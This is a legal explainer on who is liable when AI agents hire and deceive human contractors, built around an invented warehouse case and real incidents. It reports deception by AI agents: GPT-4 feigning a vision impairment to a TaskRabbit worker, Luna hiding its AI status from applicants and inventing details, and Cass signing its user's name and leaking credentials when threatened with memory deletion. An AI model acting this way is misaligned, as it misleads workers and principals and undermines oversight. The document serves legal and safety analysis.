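# Liability when AI agents hire and deceive human contractors

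## The parties, the transaction and the legal terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, posting jobs and paying, without a person approving each step. Some agents now hire people, and RentAHuman, an online marketplace set up for this, advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can also hire through an ordinary freelance site such as Upwork if its user provides a login or a card number. Agents have sometimes made false statements to the people they hired. If the person hired then loses money or gets hurt, somebody may be liable, meaning that a court can order them to pay compensation. Judges and legislatures developed the relevant law for human liars, so much of the difficulty is deciding which person or company should be responsible for an agent's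 false statements.

### The four roles and the warehouse example

Four parties matter besides the worker. The developer trains the AI model. The deployer builds that model into an agent and runs or sells it. The user gives the agent its task, and the agent acts for the user. The platform is the marketplace where the agent finds and pays the worker. The worker is the contractor, because these jobs are usually single tasks and not employment. One company can fill two roles: a shop that builds its own agent on someone else's model is both deployer and user. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, for whoever uses an AI system.)

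In an invented case, the warehouse example, a small retailer tells its AI agent to get photographs of the inside of a rival's warehouse and spend at most $400. The retailer is the user. It bought the agent from a software firm, the deployer, and the agent runs on a model trained by another company, the developer. Nobody at the three companies tells the agent to lie.

The agent posts the job on a platform and poses as "Maria, an insurance surveyor". It falsely writes that the warehouse owner has agreed to the visit and that the floor is clear, although the site plan in its files marks an open pit. A contractor accepts the job for $300 plus $35 for travel, breaks a door getting in, takes the photographs and falls into the pit. The contractor's medical bills come to $18,000, and the contractor never receives the $335. The owner wants $3,000 for the door. The agent stayed within its $400 budget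 for the job, but the amount in dispute is $21,335.

The errand is plausible, since RentAHuman suggests sending someone "to inspect a storefront" as a typical use. The price is fairly high. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on that marketplace on one day in February 2026 and found a median price of $25 per worker. The highest price was $1,000, excluding two joke listings.

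### How the hire runs, and who controls each step

The transaction starts when the user, here a retailer, instructs the agent. The retailer chooses the goal, the spending limit and the accounts the agent may use, but not the method. *Acting with AI*, a 2026 paper on tort liability for AI agents, emphasizes that the user's plan ends at the desired outcome and that the agent largely generates the means by itself.

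Then the agent makes a plan. As Kolt (2026) describes in *Governing AI Agents*, an agent usually breaks a large task into smaller ones, stores what it needs in an external memory, and calls outside software to search, write or pay. For the warehouse, the subtasks might be to find someone nearby, give them a reason to go in, and collect the pictures. The agent invents the insurance survey at this point without any human writing it, but humans shaped the conditions that allowed it to. The developer trained the model and set its safeguards, and Krook stresses that these safeguards and the developer's standing instructions apply in the background whatever the user types. A separate deployer normally adds its own standing instructions.

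Posting a job requires an account that leads back to a person or company. Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman* reproduces the marketplace's instructions to agents. Any agent may browse worker profiles without logging in, but to post a job or message a worker it needs a digital key linked to an "operator" account. In the recommended set-up, the agent obtains a short code and asks its operator to enter it on the site. The deployer can also restrict what the agent does. Sazabi, a company whose agent connects to the marketplace, stores the customer's key and provides a read-only switch and separate controls for individual tools. With the switch on, an agent could look for workers but could not post jobs or pay.

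The platform controls what the worker sees. Of the 303 jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar examined, 99 had come in through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so this does not prove that AI agents wrote the posts. But 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99, were labelled "human", so workers could learn nothing from the label. The platform could also have screened the posts. Seven simple rules that the two researchers wrote after the fact caught 51 abusive listings and flagged one harmless one.

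Humans have the least control over the next stage, messaging. The agent writes to the contractor directly and answers questions. If the contractor asks whether the floor is safe, the agent replies without anyone at the retailer reading the answer first. Acceptance can be just as automatic. RentAHuman lets customers pick the worker themselves or have the agent "make the match", and the agent can accept an applicant with a single command.

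During the work, the contractor controls their own movements but relies on what "Maria" wrote. The contractor then sends proof of the finished job. The marketplace holds the customer's money in escrow and releases it when the customer approves the work. For a direct hire, according to Open Skill Index, the customer deposits the money up front and the worker receives it automatically two days after the deadline, unless the customer opens a dispute. The instructions do not mention this guarantee for public posts. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of 37 jobs marked "completed" showed no worker as hired, which suggests that a customer can close a public post without paying anyone. A contractor who does the work before the hire is recorded therefore risks not being paid.

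### Four kinds of lie

The false statements in the warehouse example fall into four kinds, according to what they are about.

| Subject | What the agent wrote | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hiring | Maria, an insurance surveyor | Software acting for a competing retailer |
| The purpose | A survey to which the owner has agreed | Photographs for a rival, without the owner's knowledge |
| The pay | $300 plus $35 for travel | No payment |
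| The danger | The floor is clear | The site plan marks an open pit |

The three lies cause different harm. The lie about who is hiring includes both the false name and job and the pretence of being human. It may not harm the contractor by itself, since many people would photograph a warehouse for a piece of software if the pay were good. The lie about the purpose is worse, because it leads the contractor to enter someone else's property without permission and face the owner's claim. The lie about danger leads to the $18,000.

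A promise to pay is a lie only if whoever made it never intended to keep it. Otherwise, failing to pay is a breach of contract, for which the law has a simpler remedy. It is unclear what it means for software to intend to pay, so a deceived contractor may have to argue both fraud and, in the alternative, breach of contract.

An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on the marketplace see only the description of their task, not the objective behind it. Courts generally treat silence more leniently than a false statement, so a post that asked for photographs without giving a reason would leave the contractor with a weaker case than Maria's invented survey does.

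### Contract, tort and agency

Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* distinguishes two main sources of civil liability: responsibilities that people take on voluntarily and liability that the law imposes on them. A contract, which is an agreement that a court will enforce, belongs to the first category. The contractor's claim for the $335 is a contract claim because somebody promised the money and did not pay. A false statement of fact that led the contractor to agree is a misrepresentation. It may allow rescission, which means undoing the contract so that each side returns what it received.

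Tort law covers civil wrongs and does not require an agreement between the parties. The warehouse owner had no contract with anyone in the story, so the owner's claim for the door has to be a tort claim. The torts that matter most for deceived contractors are fraud and negligence. Fraud requires scienter, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care where the law demands it, but it protects people against injury and property damage much more readily than against purely financial loss. The $18,000 follows from an injury. The unpaid fee is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damaged property, so the contractor will find it hard to recover the fee in negligence.

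Agency law involves a principal, an agent who acts for the principal, and the outsider with whom the agent deals. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. An agent who stays within their authority can bind the principal to a contract.

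An agent often has authority to do more than the instruction states. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, when the postal service would have charged $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do that, because the test is what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. By that test, a human assistant to the retailer could surely have spent $335 on a photographer, but it is much harder to see how the assistant could reasonably have believed that the retailer wanted a fake insurance survey. Apparent authority can also bind a principal whose own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had power to act.

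Agency law also helps decide who pays for torts. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the person paying was not at fault. Employers are vicariously liable for their employees, but those who hire independent contractors are mostly not liable for them. *Acting with AI* explains that the distinction depends on whether the hirer controls how the work is done or only what the result should be. Platforms usually try to settle workers' status in advance. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, for example, provides that workers are independent contractors, not employees of the platform or its customers. A court can disregard such a label, and *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary in JURIST, argues that the case for employment grows stronger the more exactly an algorithm dictates the task.

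### Why nobody can sue the software

In computing, an "agent" is software that acts toward a goal, but in law an agent must be a person, either a human being or an organisation such as a company. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. American agency law has treated a program as an instrument of the person using it.

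People can sue a company, although it is not human, because legislation makes it a legal person that can own property, owe debts and answer a claim in court. No legislation does this for AI agents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. Even if a judge entered judgment against "Maria", the contractor would have nothing to collect.

The contractor therefore needs attribution, which means legally treating the software's actions as those of a particular person or company. JURIST's commentator lists the developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as possible other parties to the contract. In the warehouse example, the account owner is most naturally the retailer, but it could be a deployer that posts jobs through its own account.

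Scholars disagree about how far agency law can help with this step. Kolt finds it useful for diagnosing problems, since AI agents raise the familiar ones of hidden information, unclear authority and divided loyalty. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that is fast and hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl would not apply agency law directly. They use it to identify harms, which they prefer to prevent by technical means, such as limiting which outside systems the agent can reach. *Acting with AI* takes the comparison with human hiring furthest. It argues that if the user set only a harmless goal and the agent chose a wrongful method, liability should fall on the developer or deployer and not automatically on the user. The retailer would benefit if courts adopted this proposal.

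### The Restatements and the Legal Statement

The Restatements, which come up constantly in this area, are summaries of American case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. There are separate Restatements for contracts, torts and agency. The third Restatement of agency dates from 2006, and Kolt calls it the most authoritative text on the subject. The Restatements are not themselves law. Courts rely on them more than on most commentary, but as the online course provider Sophia notes, not every state follows them exactly. A contractor's lawyer would therefore cite the Restatement and then check what the courts in that state have done.

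In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the Taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who is one of the most senior judges in England. Six lawyers drafted the Statement with help from a wider expert group, and the Taskforce consulted on a draft at the start of the year. The Statement does not bind any court, but it may carry weight. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

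Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, explains that the Statement covers harm by people who did not set out to cause it, which fits the retailer in the warehouse example because it never asked for a lie. The Statement leaves out the formation of contracts by AI. It is therefore relevant to the pit and Maria's false statements, but not to whether the contractor had a contract with the retailer.

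### The questions for a court

To decide the contractor's and the owner's claims, a court would have to work through roughly these questions. A "no" to an early question need not end the case, because a tort claim can survive without a contract.

1. Did the exchange of messages create a contract, and who is on the other side of it?
2. Which of the agent's statements were false, and did the contractor take the job because of them?
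3. To which person or company does the law attribute those statements?
4. What did that person or company know, and what should it have done to prevent the lie?
5. Did the developer, the deployer or the platform break a duty of its own, whoever the statements belong to?
6. Did the lie or the carelessness cause the loss, and does the claim cover that kind of loss?
7. Does a statute give the contractor a right to payment or disclosure that does not depend on the earlier answers?
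8. If more than one party is liable, how much of the $21,335 does each of them pay?

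## What AI agents have told the people they hired

AI agents have told real workers some of the things that "Maria" tells the contractor in the warehouse example. In most of the known cases, the statements were about who was hiring. How much the agent did by itself matters in each case, because a court will want to know what the people behind it knew and could have prevented.

### The TaskRabbit test

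The best-known case comes from a 2023 safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could carry out tasks in the world on its own. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep software out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and asked for help with the puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

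OpenAI described the exchange in the safety document it published with GPT-4. The testers suggested TaskRabbit, and a person carried out the model's commands on the site because the model could not use a web browser. The model came up with the excuse itself, but it did not plan and run the whole exchange, as many people believed. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the test is now mainly of historical interest. The worker would also have a weak legal claim, because someone who is paid the agreed fee for solving a puzzle has lost very little, even when the lie is this blatant.

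### Luna recruits a shop's staff

In April 2026, a shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco, managed by an AI agent named Luna. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests what AI systems can do with little supervision, built Luna on an Anthropic model. Andon Labs is therefore both deployer and user, and Anthropic is the developer.

NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that people at Andon Labs signed the lease, built the technical systems and opened Luna's bank and email accounts. They capped its spending at about $100,000 and continued to approve significant purchases. They also gave it a list of tasks to do before the opening, including hiring somebody to run the shop from day to day. Within those limits, Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and ordered the internet connection.

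Luna also wrote the job advertisement, set the pay and posted the job on Indeed. At first the only benefit it offered was a discount on merchandise. By Luna's own count, more than 100 people applied. It interviewed about 20 of them over Google Meet with its camera off, and hired two. Some applicants received an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent in charge of another Andon Labs business, a café, also advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

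Luna decided not to tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, it answered that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". It said the information would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Andon Labs gives a milder account on its website, quoted by Good Morning America, where it says that Luna disclosed it was an AI when asked "but didn't always lead with it". That is still better than the behaviour of GPT-4, which lied when asked directly.

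Luna's explanation would be awkward for Andon Labs in court. Luna predicted that good applicants would drop out if they learned that software was hiring them, which suggests the fact mattered to their decision. Whether a worker has any remedy for an AI's silence about being an AI depends on the law of misrepresentation. By NBC's account, Luna made the choice to keep quiet, but once an Andon Labs employee had questioned Luna and read its answer, the company knew what applicants were not being told.

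Unlike the contractor, the two recruits are employed by Andon Labs itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. They can claim their wages from a known company whatever Luna told them. According to Fortune, the company promised at the launch that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The Next Web says the harder question about liability arises only "when nobody stands behind the agent".

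### The mural painter

Luna also hired a painter for a mural, whose situation was much closer to that of the contractor in the warehouse example. Luna sent its design of a smiling moon to several local businesses through the review site Yelp and picked one. The painter told NBC News that they had no idea at first that they were dealing with an AI. They said the experience "felt a bit like a scam" and was not straightforward until they confronted Luna, but they finished the job.

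The painter's complaint to NBC was about doing publicity for an AI laboratory, not about the money. They avoid using AI themselves, partly on environmental grounds. So a lie or silence about who is hiring can matter to a worker even if the pay is good and the work is safe, though that harm would be difficult to value in money. The painter also seems to have gone on to paint the wall after finding out, which makes their complaint weaker than if they had walked away.

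Some of what Luna said was false. It told another art supplier that it "would be happy to come by the studio", although it has no body. It told an NBC reporter by phone that it had ordered tea from a vendor, then emailed to say that the shop did not sell tea. It also claimed to have signed the lease. Luna said that it tends to invent "plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". Andon Labs found the voice system, which ran on a cheaper and faster Google model, much less reliable than the written one, and stopped using it to communicate with Luna. According to The Next Web, an earlier shop agent, which Anthropic ran in its lunchroom in partnership with Andon Labs, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

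The decision to keep quiet in job interviews had a purpose, but it is hard to see what Luna stood to gain from falsehoods like the one about the tea. The difference hardly matters to a contractor who asks whether a floor is safe, because a false "yes" is equally dangerous with or without a purpose behind it. It may matter a great deal for fraud. After the telephone call, Andon Labs knew that its agent made things up, so it would struggle to claim that the next falsehood was a surprise.

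Luna has a habit of inventing things, such as its claim to have signed the lease, so its account of its own independence may be right but is also unreliable. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck.

### How much control Andon Labs had

Luna dismissed an employee in August 2026, which was a better test of its independence. According to Pirate Wires, it had hired three people by then. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs said the dismissal was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human, but admitted that "we had to remind her to act".

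The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a rule that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and that repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, but it then lost track of the handbook that contained the rule. Andon Labs told it to do "a deep memory search" and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member also told Luna about earlier warnings. Even then, Luna first recommended another formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

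It is a stretch to describe this as an AI firing someone. Andon Labs did replay the situation with other models and reported that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. But a replay starts from the facts that people had already put in front of the agent. (The reports do not even agree on the model. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model NBC had reported in April.)

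The episode is relevant to deception because it shows how easily Andon Labs could steer its agent. Andon Labs got Luna to look up a forgotten rule and change its recommendation, so it could presumably also have told Luna to begin every interview by saying that it was an AI. Although Luna made the original choice, Andon Labs could decide whether to leave it in place.

### Cass signs its user's name

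Instructions do not always work, however. The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass using OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card, and about two weeks to work. None of the tasks recounted in Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) involved hiring anyone, so Cass is evidence about how agents treat outsiders in general.

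Fry's team asked Cass to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. Cass found the right address and filed a complaint, but it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament without being asked and signed the letter with Fry's name. Unlike the invented "Maria", Fry is a real person, so an outsider who received such a letter would at least know whom to pursue, but Fry would have to explain that she had not written it.

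Later the team had Cass run an online shop for novelty mugs and threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold one by nine the next morning. Cass sent many messages and posts, and told a newspaper's technology editor that it was an AI facing deletion, but it sold nothing. Cass volunteered that it was an AI, while Luna had held this back. The most likely reason is that being an AI made Cass's story more interesting to the press but would have made Luna's job advertisement less appealing to applicants. If so, workers cannot count on an agent to disclose that it is an AI when doing so would put them off.

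In the last experiment, the team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George, who was really Fry on a different telephone. George told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass handed over its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

The retailer in the warehouse example might therefore have told its agent never to lie, and the agent might still have misled Maria. A stranger might even have supplied the lie, for example by persuading the agent that the pit had been filled in. Mehta and Deshkumar think this kind of manipulation is possible on RentAHuman, but they saw no instance of it there.

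### How often models mislead people

A few stories don't show how often AI agents lie. In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by giving language models goals that conflicted with telling the truth and having them talk to simulated people over several turns. Every model they tested was truthful less than half of the time. Instructing the models to be truthful helped, but some still lied.

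The researchers designed the scenarios so that honesty would make the agent's goal harder to reach. An ordinary job post has no such conflict, but the warehouse job does, because few people would go into the building if the agent wrote that a competitor wanted pictures and the owner did not know. The test is therefore a better guide to jobs like that one than to hiring in general. Its models, which included GPT-4o, are also well out of date, so the figure should not be read as a rate for the agents in use now.

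### What the RentAHuman posts contain

Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman covers far more jobs, but in less depth. Its 303 posts date from 5 to 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 arrived through channels for software: 47 through a connection designed for AI agents and 52 through a digital key that any program can use. The platform's server labels each post by channel, so a customer cannot fake the label. But a program that operates an ordinary web browser would look like a person, so 99 is the minimum number of automated posts.

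Some of the accounts were almost certainly automated. One posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". One group of posts told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which makes sense if a program was collecting the results there. But a person may have written the script or approved each post, so the study doesn't show how many of the jobs an agent came up with.

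Almost every post is labeled "human", but Mehta and Deshkumar write that the field defaults to "human" for posts that come from software. If so, the false label comes from the platform's design and could appear without any agent choosing it. Some posts were open in their text about coming from software. One account gave "I need a body" as its reason for offering $90 for the design of a robot shell.

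Two researchers independently read all 303 posts to find abusive ones, marking each as relevant to security or not. They discussed any disagreements and counted a post as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the abusive posts into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Posts | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk or fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 | Creating Gmail accounts, with up to 100 places |
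| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Information gathering | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with 500 places |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

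The study's summary gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all the posts, including harmless ones. The six classes add up to 35 posts, yet the researchers counted 51 abusive posts when they tested their screening rules. They report an agreement score of 0.86 for the first round of reading, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But they also report 24 disagreements among the 303 posts, which limits the score to about 0.84. If 51 posts were abusive, the score would be nearer 0.7. That is still respectable, but the counts are best treated as approximate.

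The screening rules probably also look better than they are, because the researchers tested them only on posts they had already labelled. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a customer who knew the rules could get around several of them by rewording a post.

Abuse is also different from deceiving the worker. Someone who agrees to open Gmail accounts in bulk knows what the job is, and the most explicit impersonation post demanded "discretion and confidentiality" from the start. The library calls are closer to the warehouse example, because asking for opening hours seems innocent and the worker cannot see what the answers are for. Someone could commit a crime in the same way, through a worker who suspects nothing.

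It is also unclear whether AI agents make a marketplace worse. The 51 posts are about 17% of the sample. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research in which around 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, involved abuse. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to blame the abuse on the software. More than half of the RentAHuman posts also date from the launch week, when experiments and pranks were likely.

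The most serious gap is that the researchers could not see private messages. In the warehouse example, an agent might well keep its public post bland and say the floor is clear only in a private reply when the contractor asks. A study of public posts would miss that lie.

### Work without pay

One of the two researchers also tried the marketplace as a worker, applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar call this pattern "engage-then-ghost", in which the customer gets what it wanted while the worker is still an applicant and no payment is due.

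The researchers believe that customers exploit this systematically, based on 35 "completed" jobs that showed no worker as hired. This evidence is thin, because a customer may close a post after changing their mind or finding someone elsewhere. The researchers also concede that a new marketplace will have few finished transactions anyway. When they collected the posts, customers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. They also do not identify who was behind the Instagram job, so the one documented case of unpaid work may have involved a human customer and no AI agent.

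The researcher lost almost nothing, but the order of events would matter just as much if the sum were larger. The contractor in the warehouse example accepted the job at a stated price before going in, and so has a better claim to the $335, provided that exchanging messages with software can create a contract.

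## Who is bound by a contract that software makes

To claim the $335, the contractor in the warehouse example has to show that a contract existed and that the retailer was a party to it. The retailer will probably reply that nobody at the company wrote the job post, read the contractor's messages or even knew the contractor existed. That reply should fail in the United States, because legislation from around 2000 lets software make contracts for the people who use it. The outcome is less clear when the agent promises more than its user wanted to pay, or hides who the user is.

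### Contracts that no human reviewed

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for state legislatures to adopt. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has adopted it.

UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for software that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, such software can form a contract with another program, even if no human knew about the contract. It can also form one with a person who does something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. A contractor who accepts a job post fits that description. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the rule in almost the same words.

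Contract law normally requires each side to intend to make a deal, and software has no intentions that a court would recognize. Under the official comments on UETA, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The retailer told its agent to get photographs and gave it $400 to spend, so the retailer intended to pay somebody for the job and did not need to know who that would be.

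UETA does not change the rest of contract law. A contract still needs an offer, an acceptance and reasonably clear terms. Both sides must also have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their use of an online marketplace. If the agent had written only that it "might need someone on Thursday", the contractor would have no contract, just as if a human had written it. Under section 15, a message counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, whether or not anyone reads it. So if the contractor asked for the extra $35 for travel in a private message and the agent agreed, the retailer would owe that too.

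### Attribution under UETA and E-SIGN

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic message to a person "if it was the act of the person". Under the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, a "tool of that person", so no one can blame the machine instead of the person behind it. The contractor can use any evidence to prove that the message came from that person or their agent, and the comments mention numerical codes and digital keys. On a marketplace like RentAHuman, the key used for Maria's post should therefore identify whoever holds the operator account.

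The comments are less clear about who that person is when several companies are involved. One comment refers to the person "operating or programing the machine". In 1999 a single company often did both, but in the warehouse example the retailer operates the agent and the deployer programmed it. UETA's introductory note says that the actions of such machines bind the machine's user, which suggests that the retailer is bound.

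A court is unlikely to accept a retailer's argument that its AI agent is too independent to be a tool. If the agent were neither a tool nor a legal person, nobody would have hired the contractor, and the retailer would get its photographs for free. That result would conflict with the statute's purpose of making electronic deals enforceable. The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts under preset conditions. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of it.

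The federal E-SIGN Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004), covers interstate and foreign commerce. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable. In New York, it therefore defeats the objection that software made the contract, but the contractor still needs another rule to attribute the software's action to the retailer.

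### Unexpected actions and the UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. It was written with AI in mind and expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input, as agents built on language models often do.

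Article 5 is similar to section 14 of UETA in that a contract remains valid even if no human reviewed the steps that led to it. Article 7 attributes the system's actions by any procedure that the parties agreed on, which can include a platform's rules. If they agreed on none, it attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to the guide, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The retailer chose the errand, set the budget and wanted the pictures, so its link to the hire is stronger than the deployer's.

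Under Article 7, a surprising outcome alone also does not defeat attribution, so the retailer could not avoid attribution by showing that it never expected an insurance survey. But attribution only identifies the person behind the act. The guide describes it as a preliminary step, after which other law decides whether that person is liable.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a limited defence. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

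Three versions of the warehouse job show how this would work:

- The agent offers $3,350 because it misplaces a decimal point. The retailer had set a $400 limit and could hardly have expected this. The contractor should probably have been suspicious too, since that is far above any serious offer in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample of RentAHuman jobs. Article 8 might well protect the retailer.
- The agent offers $450. The retailer may be just as surprised, but the contractor has no way of knowing about the limit and can rely on the offer.
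- The agent offers $335 and invents the survey. The contractor believes the story, so the second condition fails. The first is doubtful as well, because people who use AI agents have good reason to expect that they sometimes make things up.

Article 10 adds that using an automated system is not by itself an excuse for breaking a legal rule. UNCITRAL's guide says the rule also applies to failing to perform a contract, so the retailer could not avoid paying by pointing out that the agent handled payments.

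*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses that businesses could use without waiting for legislation, either in their own contracts or in a platform's user terms. It is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. The two drafters found no common definition of an "unexpected outcome", so they offer three: an action outside the limits set in the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that departs from the user's chosen settings.

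The choice of definition could matter a lot to a worker. Under the last one, the $450 offer might count as unexpected because of a budget that only the retailer could see. The drafters wrote the clauses for dealings between businesses and say they would need adjusting for consumers. It seems sensible to adjust them for people who take $25 jobs on a marketplace too.

### An insurer and its computer

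American courts were holding companies to their computers' output well before any of these texts existed. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided one such case, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, in 1972. A driver had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

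By Monday, October 6, an adjuster and a claims superintendent at State Farm knew what had happened. Another division entered the payment into the computer anyway, and the computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, which was 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the reinstatement notice on October 10 and waited until November 18 to tell the driver that he had no cover.

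State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse, because the reinstatement came from "the unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer". The court disagreed, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and upheld the judgment for the driver.

The decision is narrower than that line suggests, because it was based on waiver, which means knowingly giving up a right. State Farm's employees had all the relevant facts before the notice went out, and the court treated the company as knowing what its departments knew between them. Nobody at the retailer knew about Maria, so the contractor could not make the same argument. But the contractor needs only an offer and an acceptance to claim the fee, not a waiver.

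The court also relied on the idea that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. That was a fair description of an insurer's billing system in 1969. It is a poor description of an agent that makes up a surveyor, and a court today would need a different reason for holding the retailer to its agent's promises. The best one is probably that the retailer chose to send the agent out to make deals and stood to benefit from them. (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 Canadian decision about a chatbot's wrong answer on fares, belongs with negligent misstatement and not with contract.)

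### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) considers whose knowledge matters when programs make a contract and one side says it was a mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. In April 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that produced those offers, so most of them disappeared.

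The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that his software would keep running in an empty market. The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the normal rate, that ether would have cost about 12 bitcoin.

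Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was wrong about a basic term of the contract if the other party knew about the mistake.

None of the people involved knew about the trades as they happened, but the court held that this did not prevent a contract. It drew on a 2007 English case in which insurers let software issue policies for them. The judge in that case held the insurers to those policies even if they did not yet know the policies existed, and compared the software to a car park ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by having it ready to take money.

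Four of the five judges held that what mattered was what the programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he had not. The four judges added that knowledge gained after the programming also counts, up to the moment the contract is made, so a person who discovers the problem in that period and lets the program run to profit from it can lose the deal. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the trades. B2C2 won its contract claim.

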